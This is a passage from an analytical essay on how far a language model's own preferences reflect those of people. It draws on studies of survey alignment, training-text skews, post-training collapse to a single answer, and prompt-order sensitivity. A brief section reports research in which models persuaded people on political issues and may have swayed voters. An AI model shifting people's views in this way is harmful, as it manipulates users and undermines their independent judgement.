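Stich and Weinberg (2001), in *Jackson's Empirical Assumptions*, object that students who choose philosophy at elite universities are an unusual sample, and that a show of hands in front of a professor discourages dissent. They describe an experiment about Bob and Jill. Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob believes that she drives an American car. Thieves have recently stolen the Buick, and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, also American, so Bob's belief is true only by luck. Of participants with a European background, 74 per cent answered that Bob only believes it, but 57 per cent of those with an East Asian background and 61 per cent of those with an Indian or Pakistani background answered that he really knows it. Later work makes this contrast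 less certain. According to Turri, in *Experimental Epistemology and “Gettier” Cases*, some important tendencies in such judgments appear to hold across demographic groups, though philosophers have also been wrong about how people judge some of the cases.

Either way, it took surveys to find out whether the philosophers were typical. A model has even less reason than a philosopher to assume that its judgments are typical. It writes fluent English, but Cavell's argument gives native speakers authority because English is whatever they speak. Hansen takes from Cavell the point that a native speaker can claim what "we" say without evidence, while a linguist who is not a native speaker needs evidence for the corresponding claim. A model is in the linguist's position. Its judgments may be reliable, but if they differ from those of English speakers in general, the model is wrong.

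Competence is also less useful for judging preferences than for judging language. *No Picnic* (Sandis 2021) defends Cavell with Ryle's distinction between the use of a word, which can be correct or incorrect, and its usage, which is what people do. A poll could show that most people say "beg the question" when they mean "raise the question", but not that they are right to. The share of people who prefer something is like usage. If 60 per cent of people would choose the happy life, the other 40 per cent have not made a mistake, and nobody could work out the figure from competence alone. Competence helps only with the parts of a question that have a correct answer. A model's command of English may let it recognise that one of the charity's draft letters sounds curt, but it needs knowledge of the donors to say whether they would mind.

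### Why a summary can beat a member

A model's best claim is that its leaning summarises what many people have written. Pretraining encourages this. Suppose that 80 per cent of the writers who reach a certain point in an argument about how to live go on to favour a quiet life, and that a model gives this continuation a probability of *q*. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever the writer actually wrote, so its average penalty is

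−0.8 × log(q) − 0.2 × log(1 − q)

This is smallest when *q* is 0.8. A base model that predicts well therefore learns what share of writers would write each continuation, and if it always picks the likelier one, it gives the majority's answer. Whether the finished assistant still does so depends on its post-training.

A summary of this kind can predict a person's choice better than another person's choice can. Suppose 80 per cent of a population prefer A and the rest prefer B. Two people chosen at random agree if both prefer A or both prefer B, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. A source that always names the majority's choice agrees with a random person 80 per cent of the time. Another person's choice is a worse predictor because it has a 20 per cent chance of being the minority's choice.

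For any majority share *p*, the advantage of the summary is

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

The advantage is zero when people are evenly divided or unanimous, and it is largest, at 12.5 points, when the majority is 75 per cent.

Real summaries are sometimes wrong about what the majority prefers. A source that names the majority's choice with probability *r* agrees with a random person with probability r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p). This is higher than the probability that another member does if and only if *r* is greater than *p*. If 80 per cent of people prefer A, the source has to be right about the majority more than 80 per cent of the time to be a better guide than one person picked at random, and if 95 per cent prefer A, it has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time.

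### A test with life stories

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on a subject close to the happy and the meaningful life. The study used 28 short biographies of fictional people. In one, a folk musician from Knoxville tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and never marries. The researchers randomly varied each person's income, year of birth and age at death (between 60 and 90), and whether the story mentioned hardship at work or good health. This produced 21,270 different pairs of lives. About 2,900 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population, made 29,748 choices between them, answering "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" each time. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, chose between the same pairs before the human results were public, so it could not have learned those results from its training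 text.

The correlation between two people's choices was 0.22, which means they agreed 61 per cent of the time. The correlation between GPT-5.4's choices and a person's was 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first. The model's answer was therefore a better predictor than another American's answer of which life a random American would choose.

Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent. Abdel Haq and colleagues separated this from the other influences in three steps.

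1. **Noise.** They showed 2,051 respondents one of their pairs again about four weeks later. The correlation between the two answers was 0.49, so people chose the same life 74 per cent of the time. If people either follow a settled preference or answer at random, they answer at random 1 − √0.489, or 30 per cent, of the time. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 9 per cent for direct answers and 6 per cent with reasoning.
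2. **Heterogeneity.** People agreed with themselves more than with one another, so some of the disagreement between them reflects real differences in preference. The researchers assumed that the share who prefer a given life varies from pair to pair according to a symmetric Beta distribution. The gap between the two correlations then implies that, once the noise is removed, people divide 80 to 20 on average.
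3. **Accuracy.** With that much noise and heterogeneity, a model that always inferred the majority's preference would have a correlation with people of 0.38 when answering directly. GPT-5.4's actual correlation was 0.326, or 86 per cent of that. With reasoning, the figure was 92 per cent.

The same formulas show where the model's lead comes from. The second and fifth rows below are calculated from the published figures, and the others are measurements.

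| Source of the guess | Correlation with a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.22 | 61% |
| Another person, if they always followed their settled preference | 0.31 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, direct answer | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0.36 | 68% |
| A source that always names the majority's choice | 0.41 | 71% |
| The same person, about four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |

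Most of GPT-5.4's lead over an ordinary respondent comes from answering more consistently. A person who never answered at random would do almost as well as the model does when it answers directly. The rest of the lead comes from the advantage that a summary of a group has over a single member, and GPT-5.4 gets only part of that advantage.

The figures of 86 and 92 per cent estimate how often the model correctly infers the majority's preference. The calculation treats every other case as a coin flip, which is right half the time, so GPT-5.4's settled choice would match the majority in about 93 per cent of pairs when it answers directly. Allowing for noise in its answers, a single answer would match in about 89 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for a single human respondent. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 8 (0.89 / 0.11) for the model's answer and about 2.4 for the respondent's.

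The ratio of 8 is uncertain because the estimate of 86 per cent has a standard error of 12 points, and one standard error either way changes the ratio to about 5 or 18. The calculation also assumes the model is as likely to fail on a lopsided pair as on a close one. If it fails mostly on close pairs, which seems likely, it sides with the majority less often than these figures suggest, because close pairs have little effect on the correlation.

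### Picking the right life for the wrong reasons

A model could predict which life people choose without weighing the parts of a life as they do. To test this, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how strongly each feature influenced the choices and divided that by the influence of income, which gives the feature's value in money. Longevity influenced GPT-5.4's direct answers 1.84 times as strongly as it influenced people's, and income 1.27 times as strongly, so the value of longevity implied by the model's answers was about 45 per cent higher. The implied value of the absence of hardship at work was 32 per cent lower. Neither difference in value was statistically significant.

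Reasoning made these valuations worse. With reasoning, the model responded to longevity about twice as strongly as people did but slightly less strongly to income, so it overvalued longevity by 126 per cent, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It also overvalued avoiding hardship by 75 per cent. The researchers also compared the value of everything else in each story, such as family, friendships and career. The model's direct answers matched the human values closely, with a slope of 1.00 and 84 per cent of the variation explained. With reasoning, the slope was 1.28 and the model's values explained 58 per cent of the variation.

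Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 predict choices but made it worse at estimating what people would give up for a longer life. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning focuses the model on a story's most prominent features, which is often enough to identify the story most people prefer, while judging trade-offs depends more on intuition. They did not test this explanation, but OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 showed a similar pattern. It had the highest estimated rate of inferring the majority's preference, at 97 per cent, but also exaggerated the differences in value between stories more than any other model they tested, with a slope of 1.76. A model's leaning can therefore be good evidence about which option most people prefer even when it is poor evidence about how much more they value it.

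The direct answers were flawed too, because they depended on which story came first. People had a slight order bias, and GPT-5.4's was about five times as strong in the opposite direction. A user who asks a model directly should ask twice, changing the order of the options the second time.

### A preference with a nationality attached

GPT-5.4's answers were not quite leanings, because the prompt told the model that it was an American over 18 and then asked which life it would prefer for itself. For direct answers, the researchers also supplied the start of the reply, "I prefer the life of the person in Option", so the model only had to add a letter.

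The role has little detail, with no sex, income or region, and the model has to make a choice rather than a forecast. In the four samples of reasoning that Abdel Haq and colleagues publish, the model compares the marriages, incomes and ages at death in the two stories and picks the one it prefers. It never considers what Americans in general would choose. This is close to consulting a leaning, but the researchers report no run without the role, so the word "American" may have influenced the choice.

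Giving the model a more detailed role did not help much. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 the age, gender, marital status and number of children of the person whose choice it was predicting, the correlations hardly changed. Adding the person's answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, money and long life raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.36 for direct answers but lowered it from 0.36 to 0.33 for answers with reasoning. The descriptions changed many of the model's choices but, on the whole, did not bring them closer to the choices of the people described. We would expect this from a summary that recorded what people generally want but little about how their preferences differ.

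### Predictions and draws

Even a model that summarises opinion well does not provide a sample of it. Madden warns against treating a model's answers as random draws because they do not come from a "well-defined posterior over a human population". A posterior is the probabilities that someone holds after considering the evidence, and the spread of draws from it shows how uncertain they should be. A model's answers vary instead because a random procedure chooses among the words that its fixed parameters make likely.

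The failed tests that Madden cites date from 2024 and used GPT-4 and other models that are now old. The models' predictions drifted as they generated answers and read them back. A coherent forecaster who has heard from nobody new would make the same prediction for the 200th respondent as for the 20th. Abdel Haq and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting each pair separately.

The objection to reading the spread of a model's answers as human disagreement still applies to newer models. When GPT-5.4 was shown a pair again, it gave the same direct answer about 92 per cent of the time, although people split 80 to 20 on average. Asking it a hundred times and taking the most common answer would remove the noise but, by the formulas above, raise its correlation with a person's choice only from 0.33 to 0.36. If the model is wrong about what most people want, asking it again will not correct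 the error.

Madden recommends treating models as predictors of human responses under stated conditions and checking them against real people, including each subgroup that matters. Self-consultation can meet that standard because it only requires the model's leanings to vary with people's preferences. GPT-5.4's choices did so on questions whose answers nobody had published. This only partly supports the origin premise. The model may have learned these preferences from the books and forums in its pretraining text or from the human ratings used in post-training, and Abdel Haq and colleagues leave open how much each contributed.

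A good record also applies only to the kind of question it came from. GPT-5.4's success with American life stories is little help to the charity choosing between two draft letters. To learn how much weight to give the model's pick, the charity would have to compare the model's picks among earlier letters with how donors responded to them.

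## Whose preferences the training text records

Even if a model's leaning perfectly summarises its training text, it reflects only the views of the people who wrote that text. When some groups write more than their share, the text is misleading only on questions where those groups want something different from everyone else, so the coverage premise does not require the writers to resemble the target population in every way.

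Suppose that townspeople make up 40 per cent of a population but wrote 80 per cent of its text, and villagers wrote the rest. If 70 per cent of townspeople and 60 per cent of villagers prefer A, anyone who counts opinions in the text will put the share for A at 68 per cent (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60), when it is really 64. If only 30 per cent of villagers prefer A, the same count gives 62 per cent. The real share is then 46 per cent, so the count gets the majority wrong. With two groups, the error is

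(share of the text − share of the population) × (difference between the groups' preferences)

That is 0.4 × 10, or 4 points, in the first case and 0.4 × 40, or 16 points, in the second.

### From people to training text

Most people publish little, and those who publish a lot are not typical. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million English-language websites that have a page about whoever runs them. Three quarters belonged to organisations. Among the 2.6 million individuals, occupations in the arts, design, entertainment, sport and media were by far the most common. This skews the record towards people with something to sell or show, though the study leaves out most users of forums and social media, who are probably more varied.

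The record also favours people who write in English. Most of the sites that Lucy and colleagues could link to a country came from the United States or the United Kingdom. A model learns less from and about speakers of other languages. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes earlier work in which error rates were five times as high for languages with little digital text as for those with plenty.

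People then choose what to write about. Somebody angry about a tax might post every day, while somebody content with brown bread rarely posts about it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified large samples of documents from four pretraining collections. On average, only 5.4 per cent took a recognisably left-wing or right-wing position, and there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. The two sides also wrote about partly different subjects, with left-leaning documents typically covering minority rights and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones taxation and gun laws. A count of documents on gun laws therefore reflects who cares enough to write about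 guns as well as what people think of them.

Developers use automated filters for quality and language to discard much of the text they collect. Lucy and colleagues applied ten such filters to the websites in their study. One set of rules, from a 2021 model called Gopher, removed 47 per cent of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19 per cent of pages from legal sites. Removal rates varied less by region, from 26 per cent for Northern Europe to 31 per cent for Eastern Asia. Because some filters treat every page as if it contained only one language, they also removed English pages from countries where English is not the main language.

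Some communities are almost absent from the training text. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 pretraining collections for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Its classifier found the language in at most 0.18 per cent of the documents in any collection, and in only 0.007 per cent of one large collection. Most of the 16 filters it tested were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American Language. The measured shares are probably too high. When native speakers checked a sample from one widely used collection, they found features of the language in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had flagged. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names, and some of the genuine-looking examples were song lyrics or posts by companies. A model could learn more from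 such text about how marketers imitate Black Americans than about what Black Americans want.

Finally, repetition gives some opinions extra weight. A press release on 200 websites counts 200 times unless the developers remove the copies, and they can't easily remove 200 articles that make the same argument in different words. Developers also add weight deliberately when they choose the text for midtraining. This made little political difference for Olmo 3. Ceron and colleagues found 1.66 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the midtraining text, compared with 1.77 in the main collection. Documents' positions on eight policy issues were also very similar across the four collections, with an average correlation of 0.96. Different developers' choices therefore do little to change the overall political direction of the record, even when they change whose pages are in it.

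### What people do and what they want

Text records what people say and do, which can differ from what they prefer. If everyone in a small town eats at its only restaurant, a model trained on their posts could wrongly predict that they love the food.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether models make this kind of mistake. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, two models from 2024, about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In some runs the model read that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on, and in others it read the reverse. It then gave its own preference between a sure payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of either currency with equal probability. When the sure payment was also 10 units, in 37.5 per cent of runs the model chose it if it was in the currency people liked but not if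 it was in the other. When the sure payment was 5 units, half the lottery's expected amount, the model still did so in 17 per cent of runs.

Following other people can be sensible, since they may know something about the currency. The second experiment removed that reason by telling the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, a choice anyone would make if the two currencies were worth the same. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. GPT-4o's explanations show that it inferred a general preference for Tenits in every run.

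In the third experiment, the models read about people who could accept or refuse a coin toss that would win them 6 dollars or lose them between 2 and 7. In some descriptions, most people avoided even slightly favourable bets, and in others, most people accepted bets even when there was no expected gain. Both models shifted towards the behaviour they had read about, by about the same amount whether the supposed experiment had 10,583 participants or 43.

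The fourth experiment used real research on loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Yechiam and Tarabeih showed the models summaries of three papers that describe this tendency as a bias but report different sizes for it. In its own choices, GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after a summary that reported a ratio of 1.96, and 1.04 times as heavily after one that reported 1.07. Qwen's ratio changed much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that models copy documented human behaviour even when the text labels it a bias, so research on biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

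These experiments put the text in the prompt, so they do not show that pretraining has the same effect. The fourth experiment also told the models to answer using only the information provided, which encouraged copying. Without a paper in the prompt, GPT-4o weighted losses only 1.09 times as heavily as gains. Psychologists have written about loss aversion since the 1970s, and GPT-4o's training text must have contained much of that work, so any copying that pretraining produced was weak in this case.

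If pretraining does make models copy behaviour, a model that has learned people's loss aversion may predict very well which bets they will accept, but not which bets they would accept after thinking about the odds. The mistake about Tenits is more serious, because a model that reads a preference into every choice will misjudge what people want in either sense.

### Whose opinions models share

Researchers can also test coverage by comparing models' answers with opinion polls. They call the degree of match *opinion alignment*. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to nine models. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each option and compared it with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. For a question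 with N options in order, they calculated

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move to match the public's. Suppose a question has four options, ranging from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone chooses the first. A model that always chooses the second has an alignment of 0.67, and one that always chooses the last has an alignment of 0.

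Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The base models were closest to moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants or Catholics, while OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberals and to people with more education and money. All the models were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers.

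*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) did the same across countries, using 2,556 questions from Pew's global polls and the World Values Survey and one model from Anthropic. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When the questions were in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, its answers were still not most like those of people who speak those languages. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians in the surveys chose the economy.

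Newer models show a similar geographic pattern. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people from the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. The models had no role to play, so their answers were leanings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Swedes scored highest and Bulgarians lowest, a gap of 0.09, or a little less than half a step on a question with five options. The models also matched people better if they were more educated, financially comfortable or interested in politics. Muslims had the lowest score of any social group in the study, 0.05 below Protestants. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and homosexuality may explain part of the religious difference.

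Some of their results are hard to explain simply by who writes. People who spent the most time online matched the models better than average, as one would expect if they wrote more of the text, but so did people who spent the least. Grouped by where they lived, people on farms or in the countryside matched best. Whether old or young people matched better depended on the model. The differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted each country's respondents to have the same mix of education, income, religion and so on, so Bulgarians' low score is not just a result of Bulgaria having fewer graduates or fewer rich people.

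Scores varied more by model than by country, with model averages from 0.58 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, but it often chose the middle of the scale. A model can score high with cautious answers like these because the middle is never very far from anyone's answer.

Asking a model questions in the local language still does very little to bring its answers closer to those of the people who speak that language. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in seven languages. Asking in the local language instead of English changed many answers, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers moved closer to the speakers' own, by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B moved slightly further away.

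The same models have more information about other countries than their own answers show. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from a given country would answer, its answers came 0.073 closer to that country's on average, and much closer on religion. The training text evidently contains information about devout societies, even though the model doesn't answer like a member of one. Prediction helped much less on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how trusting Indians are and failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. On such questions the text may be a poor record, or people may tell interviewers things they don't write online.

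In the United States, the gap between the parties has persisted. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) repeated Santurkar and colleagues' test on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Its alignment was 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans, and 0.717 with liberals and 0.660 with conservatives. The most recent model in the 2023 study scored 0.721 and 0.683, so the gap has, if anything, widened.

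An average over many questions can hide much larger gaps on a single one. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models play individual Americans answering a question about vaccine safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed Democrats' answers by an average of 0.60 steps on the scale and Republicans' answers by 1.62. The errors were 0.58 and 1.23 for Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.61 and 0.86 for GPT-5.4-mini. The models did worse with Republicans even though they were told whom to imitate. On a second question, the differences between groups were smaller, and the errors were largest for people aged 56 and over.

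### Tracing opinions back to the text

A model's mismatch with the public could come from its training text or from post-training. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared models' positions with those of survey respondents and those in training text on 32 questions the US Supreme Court had ruled on, such as whether states may ban religious gatherings during a pandemic. They searched training collections for relevant documents and had another model rate which side each document took. The positions of two versions of OLMo, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, correlated with those in OLMo's own training text at 0.57 and 0.63. Of the eight models tested, most of them from 2024 or earlier, only two correlated significantly with any group of survey respondents.

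Ceron and colleagues have since found an even closer match in Olmo 3. Across eight policy issues, the positions of its base model, before any post-training, had a correlation of 0.92 with those in the main pretraining collection. Eight issues is a small sample, and the collections are too similar to identify one as the cause. In Xu and colleagues' study, most models even correlated with collections that their developers may not have used. Still, the two studies together suggest that on contested political questions, a model's positions match the training text more closely than they match public opinion.

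### Agreement without insight

A model can also match a poll because it has read the result. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly because models have very probably memorised the World Values Survey, whose questions and results have circulated for decades. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that in September 2024, when asked to predict the exit poll on Kamala Harris, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a favourable rating of 42 per cent "based on current polling trends". Relying on polls was a sensible way to make a direct estimate, but published majorities could also influence a model's own leaning, much as GPT-4o adopted the taste for Tenits that it had read about.

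A memorised result may be correct, but it doesn't show how well the model will do on a question nobody has polled, such as which letter the charity's donors would like. A good match with famous surveys therefore makes the model's leanings on new questions look more reliable than they are. GPT-5.4's success with the life stories is better evidence, because those results were still unpublished.

Agreement can also arise because people take their views from models. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites an experiment by Potter and colleagues (2024) in which Trump supporters moved towards Biden after debating with a model. Ceron and colleagues also cite Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that messages written by models persuaded people on policy issues, and Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who estimated that about 13 per cent of eligible British voters may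 have used conversational AI to inform their choice. If a tenth of those voters changed their minds as a result, models would have swayed 1.3 per cent of the electorate. Influence on this scale could not explain much of the agreement between models and the public, but it could grow as more people ask models for advice.

If people have adopted a model's view, the model's leaning would describe them correctly. But the two would match regardless of what those people had wanted before, so the match would not show that the model can predict what people want on a subject they have not discussed with it. The effect could also reinforce itself, since some of those people will write down their new views, and developers may train the next model on that text and on text written by models.

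### Where a leaning starts as a fair summary

The training text best covers educated, financially comfortable and politically interested people in Scandinavia, central Europe and the wealthier English-speaking countries. The model's leaning is a reasonable first guess at their preferences on many subjects, though American conservatives are an important exception. For people the text covers badly, the leaning is a fair start only where they want much the same as the people who wrote the text. If the charity is choosing between a clear letter and a confusing one, it hardly matters who its donors are, but the model's own taste is a poor starting point for deciding whether to open with a prayer when most of the donors are elderly churchgoers.

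A user's background only partly explains how well a model matches them. In the European data, a person's country and 15 social characteristics together explained between 28 and 43 per cent of the variation in that match. Two people of the same age, faith and income in the same country can still differ widely in how much they agree with the model.

Asking several models is a poor remedy because their errors overlap. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer 60 of Durmus and colleagues' questions as people from 12 countries. Of the variation in the models' errors, 58 per cent was shared across the models, and 65 per cent of that shared part was the same in every country. Correcting the estimates with human answers from other countries helped more. Zerhoudi measured the models' average error on each question in seven of the countries and subtracted it from their estimates for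 the other five, which reduced the average error there from 19 points to 13.

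## What later training does to a model's leanings

Post-training can change a leaning that began as a fair summary of the training text. It can make a model give one answer every time where the text supported several, which hides how divided people are but may leave the majority's choice intact. It can also change which answer the model favors, which can replace the public's choice with that of a rater or a developer.

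### One answer where there were several

Jang and colleagues studied the first change with a task that doesn't involve opinions. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time, then asked it for a single answer 200 separate times. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the percentages affected only which answer it repeated. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78 per cent of cases. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 per cent of cases.

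The model could still describe the mixture of answers it failed to produce. Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target, so a 100/0 split has an error of 0.30 when the target is 70/30. Across five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 when the model gave answers one at a time and 0.03 when it wrote out a list of 20 answers or stated the percentages.

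Base models did better at giving single answers in the right proportions. The table shows the average error on five targets for three families of small open models.

| Model family | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not reliable either, and on the 70/30 target the post-trained Llama did better than its base model. The comparison was also uneven, because only the base models were given worked examples in the prompt, which they needed. Jang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with the same prompt throughout. They took the changes that post-training had made to Qwen2.5's parameters and added them to the base model in steps of 25%. The error rose at every step, from 0.198 with none of the changes to 0.459 with all of them and 0.519 at 125%.

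OLMo-2's developers released a version of the model from every stage of training, and the error rose with each stage. It was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on worked examples, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Further training does not always raise the error. A version of Qwen2.5 given much more pretraining, aimed at code, had an error of 0.168, slightly lower than the Qwen2.5 base model's.

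These small models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer and larger ones have the same problem to varying degrees. With the 70/30 instruction, GPT-5.4 came close, answering A 77 per cent of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered A every time. It also always gave 47 as its random number. Jang and colleagues ran 25 tests on five further models, including these two, and the error exceeded 0.20 in 21 of the tests.

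The same thing happens with opinions. When GPT-4o answered survey questions in the role of a described person, it gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 per cent of the pairs of person and question. This helps to explain why its pooled imitations had about twice the error of its direct estimates (0.46 against 0.22). Matching the described people to the real respondents did not reduce the error (0.48). The direct estimates still had less error on the 25 questions where they were least accurate (0.34 against 0.49), so their advantage was not limited to subjects the model had learned well.

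Asking a model the same question repeatedly is therefore of little use for estimating what share of people prefer each answer. But a model that always gives the same answer can be better at predicting the majority's choice, provided that answer is the more popular one. A base model that perfectly reproduced a 70/30 split would name the minority's option three times in ten, while a model that always gave the more popular answer would never name it.

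### Close questions and lopsided ones

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, attribute the collapse to what each stage of training rewards. Pretraining teaches a model to assign some probability to every common answer, whereas post-training with rewards favours the highest-scoring answer, so the model can do well by giving only that one.

The standard theory of training on human preferences shows how strong this effect can be. Raters compare pairs of replies, and developers reward the model for the kind of reply that raters prefer, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. If one reply chooses A and the other B, the odds that a fully trained model chooses A are

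odds before training × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

The raters' odds are the number of raters who prefer A for each one who prefers B. A common value for β is 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. Suppose the base model is equally likely to choose either option, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A. The raters' odds are then 1.5, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58, so the trained model chooses A about 98 per cent of the time. Real training usually stops short of this theoretical end point, but it moves the model in the same direction.

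The formula also shows that a model's leanings are fragile on close questions. If 55 per cent of raters prefer A, the trained model chooses A 88 per cent of the time. If 48 per cent do, it chooses A 31 per cent of the time. A 7-point difference between the raters and the public could therefore reverse the model's leaning. The same difference hardly matters on a lopsided question, because the model would choose A almost every time whether 80 or 73 per cent of raters preferred it.

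Hu and colleagues found a similar contrast in models' forecasts. They combined 20 collections of human answers, from moral dilemmas to personality tests, and had 45 models predict the share of people who gave each answer. They scored the predictions so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming that every option is equally popular. For 13 models, they could compare the base and post-trained versions. Where people nearly all agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as people became more divided, with a correlation of −0.94, and on the most divided questions the base models did better.

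The gain disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. Entropy here measures disagreement, from 0 when everyone gives the same answer to 1 when all the options are equally popular. On a question with two options, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. People divided 80 to 20 on average on the life stories that GPT-5.4 judged well, which is slightly less disagreement than the level at which the gain disappeared.

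Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to two opposing effects. Post-training directly raised the average score by 6.46 points, probably because the models followed the instructions better, and lowered it by 1.74 points by making their predictions too concentrated. Part of the measured gain may come from a difference in method, because the researchers read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters, whereas the post-trained models stated percentages. The predictions were also direct estimates rather than leanings. A leaning is a single choice and can't express a divided public, so close questions should be at least as hard for self-consultation.

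### When there is a leaning to consult

If a model's choice depends on how the question is put, the model may have no leaning on the subject. This was common in older models. *Questioning the survey responses of large language models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), as Jang and colleagues summarise it, showed that changing the order of the options pushed models' answers towards an even spread. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, GPT-3.5 described its own politics 1,030 times with the options in each order. It chose "strongly conservative" in 99.6 per cent of runs when that option came last, and "strongly liberal" in 99.3 per cent when the order was reversed. Either result alone would have suggested that the model had a very firm political identity.

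Labels can matter as well as order. Oh and Demberg (2025, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*) found that models' moral choices changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about those choices could not be upheld.

Newer and larger models give steadier answers, but these still vary with how a question is presented. According to *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), Rupprecht and colleagues found that same year that larger models were generally more robust on questions from the World Values Survey, but every model remained sensitive to paraphrases and to the order of the options. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that answers to the same survey sometimes changed with the capital letter in "God" or the spelling of "organisation". Asking each question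 in 6 to 20 wordings gave more stable results.

Most of a model's answers stay much the same when the questions are reworded. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports correlations between 0.79 and 0.97, depending on the model and the language, between answers to a 62-item political questionnaire and answers to a paraphrased version. But GPT-3.5's apparent shift of 2.1 points on the economic scale between languages disappeared when the researchers used the paraphrases.

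A model can give the same answer each time it sees a prompt without having a stable leaning, so a fair test has to change features of the question that should make no difference. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave highly consistent answers over ten runs of the same prompt (agreement of at least 0.97, where 1 is perfect). GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on the question about vaccine safety. But GPT-3.5 was nearly as consistent as Claude and Gemini when it called itself strongly conservative.

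Such a test can also make the surviving answers more informative. Suppose that on 30 per cent of questions a model simply picks the first option, and that on the rest it names the majority's choice 90 per cent of the time. If somebody asks once, with the options in random order, the model picks A with these probabilities:

- If most people prefer A: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78
- If most people prefer B: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22

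The likelihood ratio is about 3.5. It rises to 9 if the user instead asks each question with the options in both orders and keeps only the answers that agree, because this removes the questions on which the model just picks the first option. The model's answers to those questions provide no evidence about human preferences, so the user needs other evidence.

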